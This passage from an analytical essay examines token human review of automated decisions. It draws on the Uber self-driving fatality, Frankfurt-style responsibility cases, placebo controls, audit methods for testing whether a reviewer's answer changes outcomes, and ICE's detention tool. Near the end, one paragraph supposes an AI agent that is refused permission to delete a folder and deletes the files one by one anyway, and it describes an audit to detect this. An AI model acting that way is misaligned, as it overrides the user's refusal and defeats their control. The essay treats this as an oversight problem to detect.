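Reviewers with real influence don't guarantee better decisions either. A survey of over a hundred studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, cited by Wilson and colleagues, found that combinations of humans and AI performed significantly worse than the better of the two alone. The combinations lost performance on decision tasks but gained on tasks that involved creating something. Adding a person made the result worse when the AI was better alone, while adding the AI helped when the person was better. A combination can do worse than the better of the two and still outperform an unaided official, but the finding undermines the idea that a reviewer automatically makes a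 good system safer.

They advise asking what effect the person has on the decisions and what evidence there is for it, and treating a system in which she has no evident effect as probable humanwashing. This is a little hasty, because an emergency brake may go unused for years and still be worth having, and an effect can't be evident if no one has looked for it. But the deployer claims to have human oversight and holds the records, so it is reasonable to expect the deployer to look for the evidence.

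The German experiment by Starke and Lünich suggests that people care about who decides as well as about results. This counts against one reply the office could make, which is that the public isn't really misled because people want to know whether the system is safe, and "a member of staff considers every claim" roughly tells them that it is. But experiments like this measure how people respond to a description, so the trust they find is no evidence that the review works.

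### Who takes the blame

When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator often takes the blame despite having had little control over the failure, while the technology and the company behind it are protected. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that buckles in a collision to protect the people inside. The legal scholar Karen Yeung, in a Council of Europe report that Susienka quotes, describes such operators as "largely totemic humans whose central role becomes soaking up fault".

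A final sign-off makes it easy to blame a person, because it records a name and a time next to the decision. Chiodo and colleagues find that the easier it is to hold the person responsible, the harder it usually is to see how the machine reached its result. When the person and the machine go back and forth repeatedly, the machine is easier to follow, but it is hard to tell whose contribution mattered. When the person only clicks once at the end, everyone knows who clicked, but that person may not know why the software made its recommendation.

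The best-known real case is the death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk, when a test car running Uber's self-driving software hit her. The software had been driving for about 19 minutes. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat, and Uber's procedures required her to watch the road and keep her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake, ready to take over. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and cameras. The time of the alert is from Chiodo and colleagues.

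| Seconds before impact | Software | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Driving at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classes her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.6 to 1.2 | Reclassifies her, including as an unknown object and a bicyclist | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Calculates that a collision is imminent and holds off braking, with no alert | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding off | Looks up |
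| 0.2 | Sounds its first alert and starts to slow gently | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Slowing | Starts to steer |

Two features of the software made this worse. Whenever it reclassified an object, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path, so it never correctly predicted Herzberg's path across the road. Uber had also programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking because it worried about false alarms. After the pause, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. By then it was too late for that, so the car slowed gently and sounded the alert about four metres from her.

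Uber relied on the driver to deal with emergencies, but it had made her job harder. It had disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking, and had cut the crew from two people to one. It had a camera pointing at the driver but rarely checked the recordings. The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors.

The investigators nevertheless gave the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was distracted throughout the trip by her phone, on which she was streaming a television show. They concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or soften it, and a rough calculation supports this. The car was roughly 100 metres away when the software detected Herzberg. At 44 mph, a driver who takes a second and a half to react and then brakes as hard as the police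 thought the car could on that road needs about 50 metres to stop. Vasquez might not have seen Herzberg as early as the radar did, but the margin was about 50 metres.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, Shepardson reported for Reuters. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). A court could later reclassify the offence as a misdemeanour, according to LAist. Chiodo and colleagues describe her as a scapegoat who shielded the company.

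That is only partly right. Vasquez had a stop-only role, and she could have taken control of the car at once by steering, braking or accelerating, so this was not a case of a person's answer being discarded. Some of the blame was fair, because she was watching television when her job was to watch the road. But Uber's choices made a lapse of attention both more likely and more dangerous, and the criminal case left those choices out.

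In other cases, it helps to ask whether a careful person in the same seat could have changed the outcome. The safety driver in Tempe probably could have. In the benefits office with the unread field, the reviewer could not have got one more claimant paid however careful she was, so it would be a mistake to blame her for a wrong refusal. If her clicks counted but she had to judge 1,000 claims a day, she might have caught any particular error by slowing down, but only by rushing the claims after it. Most of the blame would then belong to whoever set the pace.

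Deployers have a serious argument for holding the reviewer responsible when she has the time and power to do the job. Someone has to answer for a decision that seriously harms a person, or the claimant may find that every department blames another. A reviewer who knows she'll have to answer may also take more care. But if she has neither time nor power, threatening her can't improve the decisions, and a claimant who wants an explanation gets one from a person who doesn't know the reasons.

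We can make someone answerable without choosing the person nearest to the accident. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, propose this for AI agents, which act too quickly and too often for anyone to approve each step. On their view, whoever sets the rules under which an agent acts owes an account of the harm it does, even if she was not at fault, because she had the earlier chance to take precautions. In the benefits office, that would be the deployer. The idea needs care, because their example is an academic who lets an agent run her correspondence. A user like her may have had little say in how the agent works, and she could easily become another crumple zone.

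Courts could also divide the liability. Chiodo and colleagues point to British cases about workers who developed cancer after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. No one could prove which exposure had caused the disease, so the court made each employer liable in proportion to its share of the exposure. In the Tempe case, this approach would have assigned part of the liability to the company for cutting the crew to one. It is harder to apply to a reviewer who contributed nothing, unless the court sets her share at zero.

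### Agreeing when disagreement would have changed nothing

Suppose a manager in the invented office overturns every yes that would reverse one of the software's refusals, but the reviewer doesn't know this. She reads a letter from a man who is plainly in need, dislikes his tone and clicks no. The office refuses him and he loses his flat. If she had clicked yes, the manager would have overturned it and he would still have lost his flat. She might be tempted to plead that her decision made no difference.

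Her excuse relies on an old principle, that people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. Harry Frankfurt attacked it in 1969 in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*. In his best-known case, a man called Black wants Jones to perform a certain action. Black would rather not reveal his intentions, so he waits to see what Jones decides. If Jones were about to decide against the action, Black would make him do it. But Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, and Black never intervenes. Jones couldn't have done otherwise, yet he seems just as responsible as if Black had not been there. Frankfurt argues that Black's readiness to intervene played no part in bringing about what Jones did, so it can't excuse him.

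The manager is in the position of Black in Frankfurt's example. He was ready to refuse the claim, but the reviewer refused it herself out of irritation, so he didn't have to. On Frankfurt's reasoning, the manager's readiness to intervene doesn't excuse her, because he never did.

The argument doesn't carry over to every token review. Jones performs the action, and Black is idle. In the office with the unread field, the reviewer is idle, because the software refuses the man whatever she clicks. She may be to blame for judging him spitefully, but she did not refuse his claim. Both situations can arise on the same day in the office as first described, where a yes adds 5 points to the score and claimants need 60. A claimant with 57 points loses the money because of her no, but one with 40 would have reached only 45 with her yes and been refused anyway.

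Some philosophers resist Frankfurt's conclusion by replying that Jones did have an alternative, however slight, because he could have begun to decide the other way and forced Black to act. John Martin Fischer called this a "flicker of freedom" and thought it too weak to support responsibility. The reviewer had a much more substantial alternative. She could have clicked yes, and then the manager would have had to overturn her and put his own name to the refusal. The man would still have lost his flat, but he could have used her recorded dissent in an appeal.

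David Widerker and others raise a different objection, asking how Black can know in advance what Jones will decide. If some earlier sign guarantees the decision, then anyone who thinks that we aren't responsible for decisions fixed beforehand will deny that Jones is responsible. If the sign doesn't guarantee it, Jones could still have decided otherwise. This is a serious problem for Frankfurt's example but hardly affects the office case, where the manager needs no foresight because he acts after the click. But because he acts only then, the reviewer isn't a pure Frankfurt case, since she could have clicked differently even though she couldn't have changed the result.

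The remaining question is whether she is responsible for the result as well as for the click. Peter van Inwagen held that nobody is responsible for a state of affairs they could not have prevented. In one of his examples, a man sees a crime from his window and doesn't bother to phone the police, not knowing that his phone is dead. He is to blame for not trying, but not for the fact that the police were never called. Fischer and Mark Ravizza replied with the case of an assassin who shoots a mayor for his own reasons, while a friend stands ready to make him do it if he wavers. The mayor was going to be shot either way, but the assassin still seems responsible for the shooting. A reviewer whose "no" takes effect is more like the assassin, since the claim is refused because of her answer, while a reviewer whose answer goes into a field nobody reads is closer to the man with the dead phone.

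Her reasons matter too. Frankfurt still excused people who act as they do only because they could not have done otherwise. Suppose the reviewer knows the manager will overrule a yes, because he has reversed her every time she clicked yes for someone in need. She now clicks no to avoid the argument. The certainty of being overruled explains her click and excuses her to some extent, though she could still have left a dissent on the record. An investigator who has only the log can't tell her from the reviewer who disliked the man's tone, because both decisions are logged as no.

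The manager is still to blame, and the reviewer's share of the blame doesn't reduce his. He arranged matters so that the man would lose his flat whatever the reviewer thought, and he is responsible for that arrangement even when she agrees with him.

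## When it may be right to discard an answer

Few airport X-ray screeners ever see a real bomb. To keep them alert, many airports use software that adds a picture of a gun or an explosive to the scan of an ordinary suitcase. The screener marks the bag as dangerous or lets it through, and a message then tells her that the threat was false. The airport doesn't act on her answer to a question that seemed very important, yet most people would see nothing wrong with that.

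Ignoring a reviewer's answers is not always wrong, and deployers have an interest in using that defence too broadly. If someone discovers that an office never reads its reviewer's answers, the office may well call this a trial, a quality check or a formality. Whether the defence holds depends on why the office asked for the answers, who knows what happens to them, and who is relying on them.

### Planted cases

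People who search all day for something rare tend to miss it when it appears. Chiodo and colleagues describe a possible example from the Melbourne Cricket Ground in April 2025. Two men brought firearms through a security scanner, which flagged them for a further check, but nobody passed a metal detector over the men. The guards may have been tired, and complacent after searching many people who had no weapons. If a colleague had occasionally walked through with a dummy gun, the guards would have had something to find.

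Airport screeners know that false images turn up, but not when. The airport's question is sincere even though it knows what is in the bag. Robinson and colleagues suggest that the clearest sign of a genuine questioner is a willingness to be surprised, and the airport can be surprised because the screener may miss the gun. No passenger relies on her answer about a false image, which is there to improve her answers about the real bags, where passengers do rely on her.

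Suppose the invented benefits office adds 20 made-up claims a day to the 1,000 real ones. The reviewer's time per claim falls from 28.8 seconds to 28.2, so real claimants lose almost nothing. The reviewer may lose more, because she might read a letter from a man facing eviction, worry about him over lunch and never learn that he doesn't exist. The office can prevent this by telling her the claim was made up right after she answers, as the airport does.

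Someone also has to check whether she caught the errors in the planted claims. Otherwise, the office has only given her 20 more claims to review and ignored her answers. Planted claims don't make up for ignoring her answers on real ones, since she could catch every planted error and still not get a single claimant paid.

Planting cases without warning is harder to defend. Robinson and colleagues accept that there are sometimes good reasons to override the respect a questioner owes. Police officers may test a suspect's truthfulness by asking things they already know, as long as their suspicion is warranted. A journalist may question a source to find out whether he is ignorant or lying. By analogy, an office with good reason to think one reviewer approves claims without reading them could test her secretly. It couldn't justify testing its whole staff that way, because it has no such suspicion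 of all of them and a general notice is so easy to give. Screeners who know about the false images still miss some of them, so the test works without secrecy.

### Trial runs

Before relying on new software, an office may run it alongside its staff to see how often the two disagree. Usually the staff still make the decisions and the office only records the software's results, but sometimes the software decides and the office only records the reviewer's answers.

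*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports an experiment in which the researchers openly discarded some participants' answers. They asked 288 people to forecast how 20 American high-school students had scored on a maths test, and offered them a statistical model's forecasts. Some participants had to choose between using only their own forecasts and using only the model's. Those who chose the model still entered their own forecast for every student, although their pay depended only on the model's accuracy. Beforehand, each had typed a statement that they wouldn't be able to change the model's estimates. They knew that their answers wouldn't count, and nobody else's welfare depended on those answers, so it is hard to see what anyone could object to.

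In the benefits office, discarding the reviewer's answers can leave claimants without money they are owed. Suppose the office runs a trial for ten working days, during which the software decides. Each day the software refuses 80 people whom the reviewer would pay, and she is right about 20 of them. By the end, 200 entitled people have gone without their money, and the evidence for each of them is in the office's file. It would be wrong to leave that evidence unread until the trial is over. Many clinical trials handle a similar problem by having an independent committee that looks at the results as they come in and can recommend stopping early. The office could have a second official read the 80 disagreements each day and correct the refusals that were wrong.

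The office also has to decide what to tell the reviewer. If she knows that her answers don't count, she may click carelessly, and the trial will measure her carelessness. A reasonable compromise is to tell her that her answers will count on some days of the month and not on others, without saying which. This is fair to her, but it puts claimants at risk on the days when her answers don't count, so the second official matters even more. The office should also stop assuring claimants that a member of staff considers every claim, because on those days staff can affect a decision only if there is a disagreement to look into.

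A trial also needs an end date and someone to compare the answers, because without them the office is again asking questions and filing the replies unread.

### Dissent that does not bind

In many organisations, people can record an objection to a decision they have no power to stop. A manager who reads the objection and goes ahead anyway wrongs nobody. It is harder to say whether an objection is worth anything if nobody considers it at the time.

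It can be right to discard a reviewer's answer if someone can find it later. In 1896 John Marshall Harlan was the only justice of the US Supreme Court to dissent when it upheld racial segregation on trains. His opinion didn't help the passenger who brought the case, but lawyers could still read it, and in 1954 the Court rejected segregation in public schools. A reviewer's note of disagreement can similarly help a refused claimant's appeal, if the office keeps the note and shows it to the claimant. If claimants can't see the file, the note may ease the reviewer's conscience, but it can't do much else.

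Robinson and colleagues offer another reason to welcome objections that usually fail. Groups sometimes settle too quickly on the most promising line of inquiry and neglect others that would have been fruitful. One remedy is to protect the role of devil's advocate. They tentatively add that it may even help to have a few members who ask questions without caring much about the answers. An office could ask one employee to argue against the software's refusals every Friday. Her colleagues would reject most of her arguments without wronging her, because everyone would know her role.

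The deployer must not present the dissenter as a check on its decisions. An office that records objections and never acts on them could truthfully say "A member of staff can object to any refusal", but most claimants would take this to mean that she can get the refusal changed.

### Signatures that carry no judgement

Sometimes law or morality requires a human to give an answer that a machine could have given. In an appendix, Chiodo and colleagues describe the human's contribution in such cases as moral rather than computational. Strictly speaking, nobody discards that answer, because the decision needs it.

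In the United Kingdom, a bill becomes law only when the monarch assents, and no monarch has refused since 1708. The assent is close to automatic, but it is honest because the public knows that the monarch isn't vetting the bill and relies on Parliament to do that. A witness to a will can also sign honestly without reading it, because people understand that she certifies only that she saw the person sign.

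In the same appendix, Chiodo and colleagues give a warning that seems to conflict with this. They think that a series of pointless questions the system could answer for itself, such as "What is 1+1?", may fail legal requirements for "meaningful" human input. The cases differ because an official who signs an eviction order takes on a responsibility that software can't, while a clerk who confirms a sum adds nothing. But if Susienka is right that bearing the moral weight of a decision means taking in the case, an official who signs 1,000 refusals a day bears very little of it.

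An office that wants an official to sign decisions without judging them could say so in its letters. A letter might tell the claimant that software made the decision, and that the official named at the bottom hasn't read his claim but answers for the result and will look into it if he writes to her. She can keep this modest promise if she has the power to reopen the claim. The usual wording, "your claim has been reviewed by" followed by a name, implies that an official judged the claim when nobody did.

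### Feeling heard

The hardest defence of token review to rebut is that being asked is good for people even when the answer changes nothing. A deployer might argue that if reviewers feel respected and claimants feel heard, asking has done some good, and that insisting the answer must count would take that away.

The best-known evidence comes from an experiment that the psychologists Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley published in 1990. They gave 179 students a task and set a goal for it. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenters set the goal, some only afterwards, when it could no longer make a difference, and some not at all. Students who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still rated it fairer than those who never spoke did. People therefore seem to value having a say partly for its own sake and partly for the influence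 it brings.

The experiment doesn't support leading people to believe that a decision is still open, because the students who spoke afterwards knew that the goal was already fixed. They valued an honest chance to comment, which an office could offer by inviting reviewers to comment on decisions it has already made. The higher ratings for speaking beforehand also suggest that people value having influence, which an office only pretends to give them when it hides that the decision has been made.

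Research on settings that do nothing comes closer to the deployer's case. In *The Illusion of Control* (2018), Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues used interviews and an online study to examine controls that supposedly adjusted a social media feed. Viewers were more satisfied with their feed when they had controls, whether or not the controls worked. When a feed didn't match what they had asked for, they often held themselves responsible. A reviewer in a token system might also hold herself responsible when a claim is refused, even though she couldn't have prevented it.

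A later study found a much smaller gain in satisfaction. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (2025), Hsu, Koshy and colleagues had 762 Americans browse a Twitter feed for a minute. Some had a slider that filtered posts by popularity, some had an identical slider that only shuffled them, and others had no slider or a button that only swapped the top two threads. In the 2018 work, a fake slider had raised satisfaction by about 1 point on a seven-point scale. In the 2025 study, the largest gap between any two groups was about 0.13 points, and two follow-up experiments with regular Twitter users also found very little effect. Fewer than a third of the people with the fake slider used it. Among those who did, the estimated chance of feeling in control rose from 8% to 12%.

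Hsu and colleagues think the fake slider in the 2018 experiment may have been useful. Participants saw only ten posts at a time, so moving the slider gave them more to read, and some of their satisfaction may have come from this real benefit.

Other experiments also cast doubt on the idea that people are easily fooled into feeling in control. In *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, Klusowski, Small and Simmons report 17 experiments with 10,825 participants. They found that choosing rarely makes people feel more likely to get what they want unless it really does improve their chances. Earlier research had suggested, by contrast, that people who pick their own lottery ticket feel more likely to win.

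A false belief can change how people rate their own performance. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, told participants that an AI was adapting word puzzles to suit them, when no AI was involved. This raised participants' expectations in the first experiment, with 369 people, and also their ratings of their own performance in the second, with 100 people. It had no significant effect on error rates in either experiment. The work predates the chatbots most people now use, and people who rely on those every day may be more or less easily influenced by such a claim.

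Even a large placebo effect wouldn't settle the moral question. The American Medical Association's guidelines forbid giving a placebo without the patient's informed consent. Patients are less strict. In a 2013 survey that Hsu and colleagues cite, 76% of respondents accepted placebo treatment if the doctor was certain it would help, and around 21% thought it was never acceptable. Placebos can also help patients who know what they are taking, which removes much of the reason for deceiving them.

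But in medicine, the patient who takes the sugar pill is also the one who feels better. In the benefits office, any comfort goes to the reviewer, while the claimant suffers the consequences of a check that doesn't work. If the office wants the reviewer to feel useful, it has to find a way that still protects the claimant.

### A small amount of real control

A more sophisticated version of the defence starts from the fact that people make good software worse. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) gave 292 people, mostly students in Switzerland, the kind of forecasting task that Dietvorst and colleagues had used. Participants chose between recommendations from a statistical model and from another person, knowing that the two were equally accurate on average. One group had to accept the recommendations unchanged, while the other could adjust them.

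| | Had to accept | Could adjust |
|---|---|---|
| Choices in favour of the model | 66% | about 73% |
| Confidence in the forecasts, out of 100 | 41 | 48 |
| Average error, in percentiles | 17.4 | 18.0 |

The participants who could adjust the model's recommendations were more willing to use it and more confident, but slightly less accurate. They changed 63% of the recommendations, so they weren't rubber-stamping, but their changes were poorly targeted. They adjusted only 60% of the worst recommendations, which were off by at least 26 percentiles, compared with 64% of the rest, and they made smaller adjustments to the worst ones.

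A cynical deployer could conclude that it should let people make adjustments and then discard the changes. It would keep the extra willingness and confidence and also get the lower error.

The experiment is weak evidence for that conclusion. The difference in error is 0.6 of a percentile. The participants judged American teenagers from the same nine facts that the model had, and got no feedback on their accuracy. A benefits reviewer may know something that the software doesn't, such as that a claimant's landlord has a habit of forging letters. Both this experiment and the one by Dietvorst and colleagues used simple statistical models, and Sele and Chugunova collected their data in 2021, so the figures may not carry over to current AI systems.

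A cynical deployer who is worried about bad adjustments also doesn't need to cheat, because they can limit the adjustments openly. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were considerably more likely to use an imperfect model if they could modify its forecasts, even within tight limits known in advance. In one experiment, participants could adjust each forecast by no more than 10 percentiles. In another, the size of the permitted adjustment made little difference to how many people chose the model. Participants who could make changes were also more satisfied with the process, and they forecast better because many of them would otherwise have ignored the model and guessed. Sele and Chugunova found a loss rather than a gain because they compared adjustment with full reliance on the recommendations.

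The benefits office as first described does roughly this, since a yes adds 5 points to the score. If it told the reviewer about the limit, she would have no grounds for feeling deceived and might be quite happy with it. But the claimants might still have a complaint, because someone with 40 points needs a reviewer who can add 20. People content with very little control are poor judges of whether it is enough to protect somebody else, so a survey showing that reviewers are satisfied is no evidence that a review works.

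### A rule, and a case that strains it

These cases suggest that anyone judging a real system should first ask whether anybody relies on the answer as a safeguard. If so, the deployer may not discard it unless another check serves the same purpose, however much the reviewer knows and however pleased she is to be asked. Under this rule, the unread field is not allowed, and the trial run needs a second official.

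If nobody relies on the answer, it is usually enough to disclose the practice in general terms. The screener needs to know that false images exist, but not which bag has one. The practice doesn't have to benefit her, since it exists for the passengers.

When people don't rely on their answer being used and aren't told that it will be discarded, the practice has to serve them in a way they would accept if they found out. Small talk passes this test. Robinson and colleagues give the example of someone who says "How are you?" in passing without time for the reply, which conveys some care with almost no effort. Some buttons at pedestrian crossings do nothing, and they probably pass too, because people still wait for the light that protects them. Facebook's privacy settings were different because users relied on them as a safeguard. According to Hsu and colleagues, users could restrict their data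 to "Friends Only" while Facebook went on sharing it with apps that their friends used. A lawsuit and a $5 billion settlement followed.

Hsu and colleagues also describe a harder case. Someone with an eating disorder keeps searching a video platform for dieting and exercise clips, and presses "see more like this". The platform might ignore the request without telling her. No third party relies on her answer, she may well be safer, and she might even be grateful once she has recovered. The rule as stated would allow the platform to do this.

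That conclusion is uncomfortable, mainly because "she would accept it if she knew" is easy to assert. The platform would be guessing a diagnosis from her viewing history, and it would sometimes misdiagnose people who are, for example, training for a marathon. Any company that wanted to override its users could make the same claim about their true wishes, and nobody could contradict it, since the users wouldn't know.

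Much of the difficulty disappears if the platform refuses the request without pretending to accept it. It has no duty to recommend dieting videos. It could state in its settings that it limits some kinds of content whatever users request, or let people choose such limits in advance, while they are well. The remaining objection is practical: a user who sees an open refusal may move to another platform that will give her what she wants, when a quiet refusal might have kept her safer. Where the danger is serious and the evidence about that particular person is strong, this may justify saying nothing for a while, but it would still be wrong for the platform to reply "Thanks, we'll show you more" when she presses the button.

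## How to test whether the answer can change the outcome

An office that discards its reviewer's answers rarely says so, and its managers may not know. The reviewer's screen looks the same whether or not her answers are used. Anyone who wants to find out, such as an auditor, a claimant's lawyer or the reviewer herself, needs a precise idea of what it means for an answer to affect the outcome.

### What makes a query real

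Chiodo and colleagues define a query as real only if different answers lead to different sets of possible outcomes. This rules out what they call an "all roads lead to Rome" scenario, in which the program handles different answers differently but reaches the same outcome. Suppose a yes in the invented benefits office sent a claim to a long formula and a no sent it to a short one, but both formulas always gave the same score. A programmer reading the code would see that the software uses the answer, even though the answer could never change a claimant's score.

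Their example is a program that tries to guess a whole number, n, given only that n is the sum of two other whole numbers, m and k. It asks whether m is even, and then whether k is even. The question about m is not a real query, because after the answer n could still be any number. Whether m is even or odd, adding a suitable k can give any total. The question about k is real, because its answer, combined with the answer about m, shows whether n is even or odd. But if the program had not asked about m, the answer about k would not have narrowed down n either.

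So whether a query is real depends on the whole computation, and an auditor who tests questions one at a time can reach the wrong conclusion. Suppose the office asks the reviewer about rent arrears and illness, and adds 5 points only if she says yes to both. She says no to both for a man with 57 points. Changing either answer alone leaves him at 57, which suggests that neither answer affects his outcome, but changing both raises his score to 62 and gets him paid.

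### Why the power to stop does not count

In the model, the person can respond to any query with an emergency stop, which halts the machine with no output. Chiodo and colleagues exclude this option when they compare the sets of outcomes. If they included it, every query in a system with an off-switch would count as real, because stopping always differs from carrying on, and the definition would no longer distinguish real queries from token ones.

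The exclusion makes sense in the benefits office. If the reviewer could only halt claims, she could prevent a wrong payment but not correct a wrong refusal. A man the software was about to refuse would go unpaid whether she halted his claim or let the refusal go ahead.

The claim that a reviewer who can only stop a decision doesn't change the outcome makes less sense where the person affected would be happy if nothing happened. Suppose the office also fines people for late paperwork, and the reviewer can stop any fine. Each time she does, somebody keeps their money, so she seems to have changed the outcome. The model can handle this if the auditor treats "no fine" as an output, which makes the query real. The result then depends on where the auditor draws the edge of the system, which should sensibly be where the person feels the effect. The auditor also has to check what happens after a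 stop, because if the software issues the same fine again the next morning, the reviewer has only delayed it.

### How often the answer matters in the benefits office

If scores are whole numbers, the cutoff is 60, and a yes adds 5 points, the reviewer's answer can change the outcome only for claims that arrive with 55 to 59 points.

Suppose 40 of the day's 1,000 claims fall in that band. The reviewer sees the same question on the same screen for every claim, but her answer can change the outcome only for those 40. At 28.8 seconds a claim, she spends about 7 hours and 41 minutes of her day on people she can't affect and 19 minutes on people she can. If the software asked her only about those 40, she would have 12 minutes for each.

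The 4% might be fine if the software is unreliable only near the cutoff, because the reviewer then has influence where it is needed. To find out, the auditor has to know where the software's mistakes are. Suppose it wrongly refuses 50 entitled people a day, and only 10 of them have between 55 and 59 points. A flawless reviewer could correct those 10 refusals but not the other 40, however carefully she read the letters. The share of mistakes that she could correct matters more to claimants than the share of all claims that she could change, but it is harder to measure because someone has to work out which decisions were wrong.

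### Flipping the answers

The easiest check is to trace the answer through the code, from the click to the payment. This would quickly show if the software never reads the answer. It is less reliable for showing that the answer matters, because a formula may read it and multiply it by zero, or an overnight program may recalculate every score without it. Outsiders often can't get the code. Evans and Koulish (2020) say in *Manipulating Risk* that they were the first to obtain and publish the method behind the software that advises US immigration officers on whom to detain. Officers had by then been using the software for years.

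A stronger check is to replay old cases. The auditor first runs logged claims through a copy of the software without changing anything. The copy should reproduce the decisions the office made. If it doesn't, something outside the software is determining some of the outcomes, and she needs to find out what. Then she reverses each yes-or-no answer, leaves everything else alone, reruns the claims and counts how many outcomes change.

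She has to count individual claims rather than compare totals. Suppose the reviewer approved 20 of the 40 borderline claimants and refused the other 20. Flipping every answer changes the outcome for all 40, but the office still pays the same number of people, so comparing totals would make it look as if the reviewer had no influence.

Software that contains a language model may give different results on two runs with identical inputs. The auditor can measure this variation by running the unchanged claims several times. If 2% of outcomes change between runs without any flips, and 6% change when she flips the reviewer's answers, then only about 4 percentage points of the change are due to the reviewer.

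Suppose the auditor picks 300 claims at random, flips every answer, and no outcome changes. The answer might still matter for some claims outside her sample, but she can estimate an upper limit on their share. If the answer mattered for 1% of claims, the chance of seeing no change in all 300 would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. A larger share would make that result even less likely, so she can say with 95% confidence that the answer matters for less than 1% of claims.

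Statisticians call the general version the rule of three. If something never happens in n trials, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3 divided by n. The 3 comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for p, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If 1,000 flips never changed the outcome, the limit would fall to 0.3%. In the office as first described, where the answer matters for 4% of claims, 300 flips would all leave the outcome unchanged only about once in 200,000 attempts.

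The rule holds only for a random sample. Three hundred claims from people with very high scores would show no changes in almost any system. At 1,000 claims a day, a rate under 1% could still mean nearly 10 people a day. If the office gives the auditor a working copy of the system, she can flip a whole year's answers and doesn't need to estimate from a sample. The rule is more useful to an outsider who has to submit test claims by hand and can manage only a few hundred.

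The replay also tests only what happens inside the software. If a manager later overturns the reviewer's decisions, the replay will make it look as if her answers count when in practice they don't. To detect this, the auditor needs to check the office's records for cases in which the reviewer and the software disagreed, and count how many ended the reviewer's way.

The test has to be stricter for AI agents, because an agent can get the refused result another way. Suppose an agent asks for permission to delete a folder, and the user refuses. The agent then deletes the files in it one at a time. The log would show a request and a refusal that the agent apparently respected. To catch this, an auditor would have to run the task in an isolated copy of the user's files, once with approval and once with refusal, and compare the files at the end. She would have to repeat both runs, because an agent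 may act differently each time.

### Answers that count in the wrong direction

In an appendix, Chiodo and colleagues describe a system that asks a person "real human queries" that call for genuine judgement, then ignores her answers. Their own definition rules this out, because if the program ignores the answer, every branch leads to the same outputs and the query isn't real. They seem to use "real" more loosely there, for a question that deserves a human answer. The slip is minor, but it matters to anyone applying the definition, which already excludes queries whose answers are ignored, contrary to what the appendix suggests.

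The test doesn't catch reversed queries. In the version of the office where a yes subtracts 5 points, flipping the answer changes the outcome for everyone who arrives with 60 to 64 points, so the test counts the query as real.

So a system has to meet a further condition. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose a good candidate in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), which is mainly about weapons and self-driving cars. One of their requirements, which they call tracking, is that the system should respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who control it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. They adapted the idea from Fischer and Ravizza, whose assassin example came up in connection with blame, and who thought that a person is responsible for an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons. If the reviewer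 clicks yes because a man is about to be evicted, the risk of eviction should count in favour of paying him, but in the reversed system it counts against him.

An auditor can test a simple form of this while running the flips. For each claim whose outcome changed, the auditor asks the reviewer which result they would want for a claimant in real need, then checks whether a yes moved the claim that way. A yes always does so in the office as first described and never does in the reversed one. Intermediate cases are harder to spot. For instance, a yes might add 5 points but also flag the claim for a fraud check, on the theory that desperate people have more reason to lie. The reviewer's sympathy would then help some claimants and make others lose their money.

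This check establishes that the system does what the reviewer wants, which isn't quite the same as tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require the system to respond to relevant moral reasons, and if she clicks no because she dislikes a man's tone, a system that carries out her decision is following spite. They also count the reasons of people other than the operator, such as those who designed the system or set its purpose. A flip test can show that the system didn't turn good reasons into bad results, but it can't tell whether the reviewer's reasons were good.

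A question that the machine could answer itself, such as "What is 1+1?", still passes both checks. An office equivalent is "Is the claimant's income below the limit?", with both figures on the screen. Flipping that answer might change hundreds of outcomes, always in the expected direction, but a line of code could give the same answer as the reviewer. One way to detect such questions is to have a short program answer them from the data on the screen. If it matches a careful reviewer every time, the question probably doesn't call for her judgement, though there may still be a good reason to want her signature.

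### The detention tool that stopped recommending release

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests and detains immigrants, uses a program to advise its officers on whether to detain someone while their case is pending. The program considers factors such as criminal history, employment and the risk that the person will flee. According to a lawsuit against the agency, the program could originally make four recommendations: release, release on bond, detain, or leave the decision to a supervisor. The lawsuit alleged that ICE removed the bond option in 2015 and the release option in mid-2017. According to the ABA Journal, the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, confirmed to Quartz that it had removed the release option and said it did so to match an executive order on immigration enforcement.

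After that, the program could not recommend release, whatever facts were entered about a person. Those facts could still send a case to a supervisor. But according to Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, ICE also changed the program so that it sent cases to supervisors two-thirds less often, and it began to recommend detention in more than nine cases out of ten.

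An officer could still release someone against the program's advice, and the government argued in court that the decision therefore remained "squarely in the hands of ICE personnel". In *Velesaca v. Wolf* (2020), also known as *Velesaca v. Decker*, federal judge Hellerstein looked at what the New York office had actually decided.

| New York office | January 2013 to 5 June 2017 | 6 June 2017 to September 2019 |
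|---|---|---|
| Released | about 16% | under 2% |
| Bond set | about 13% | under 0.1% |
| Detained without bond, among people the program rated low-risk | about 53% | over 96% |

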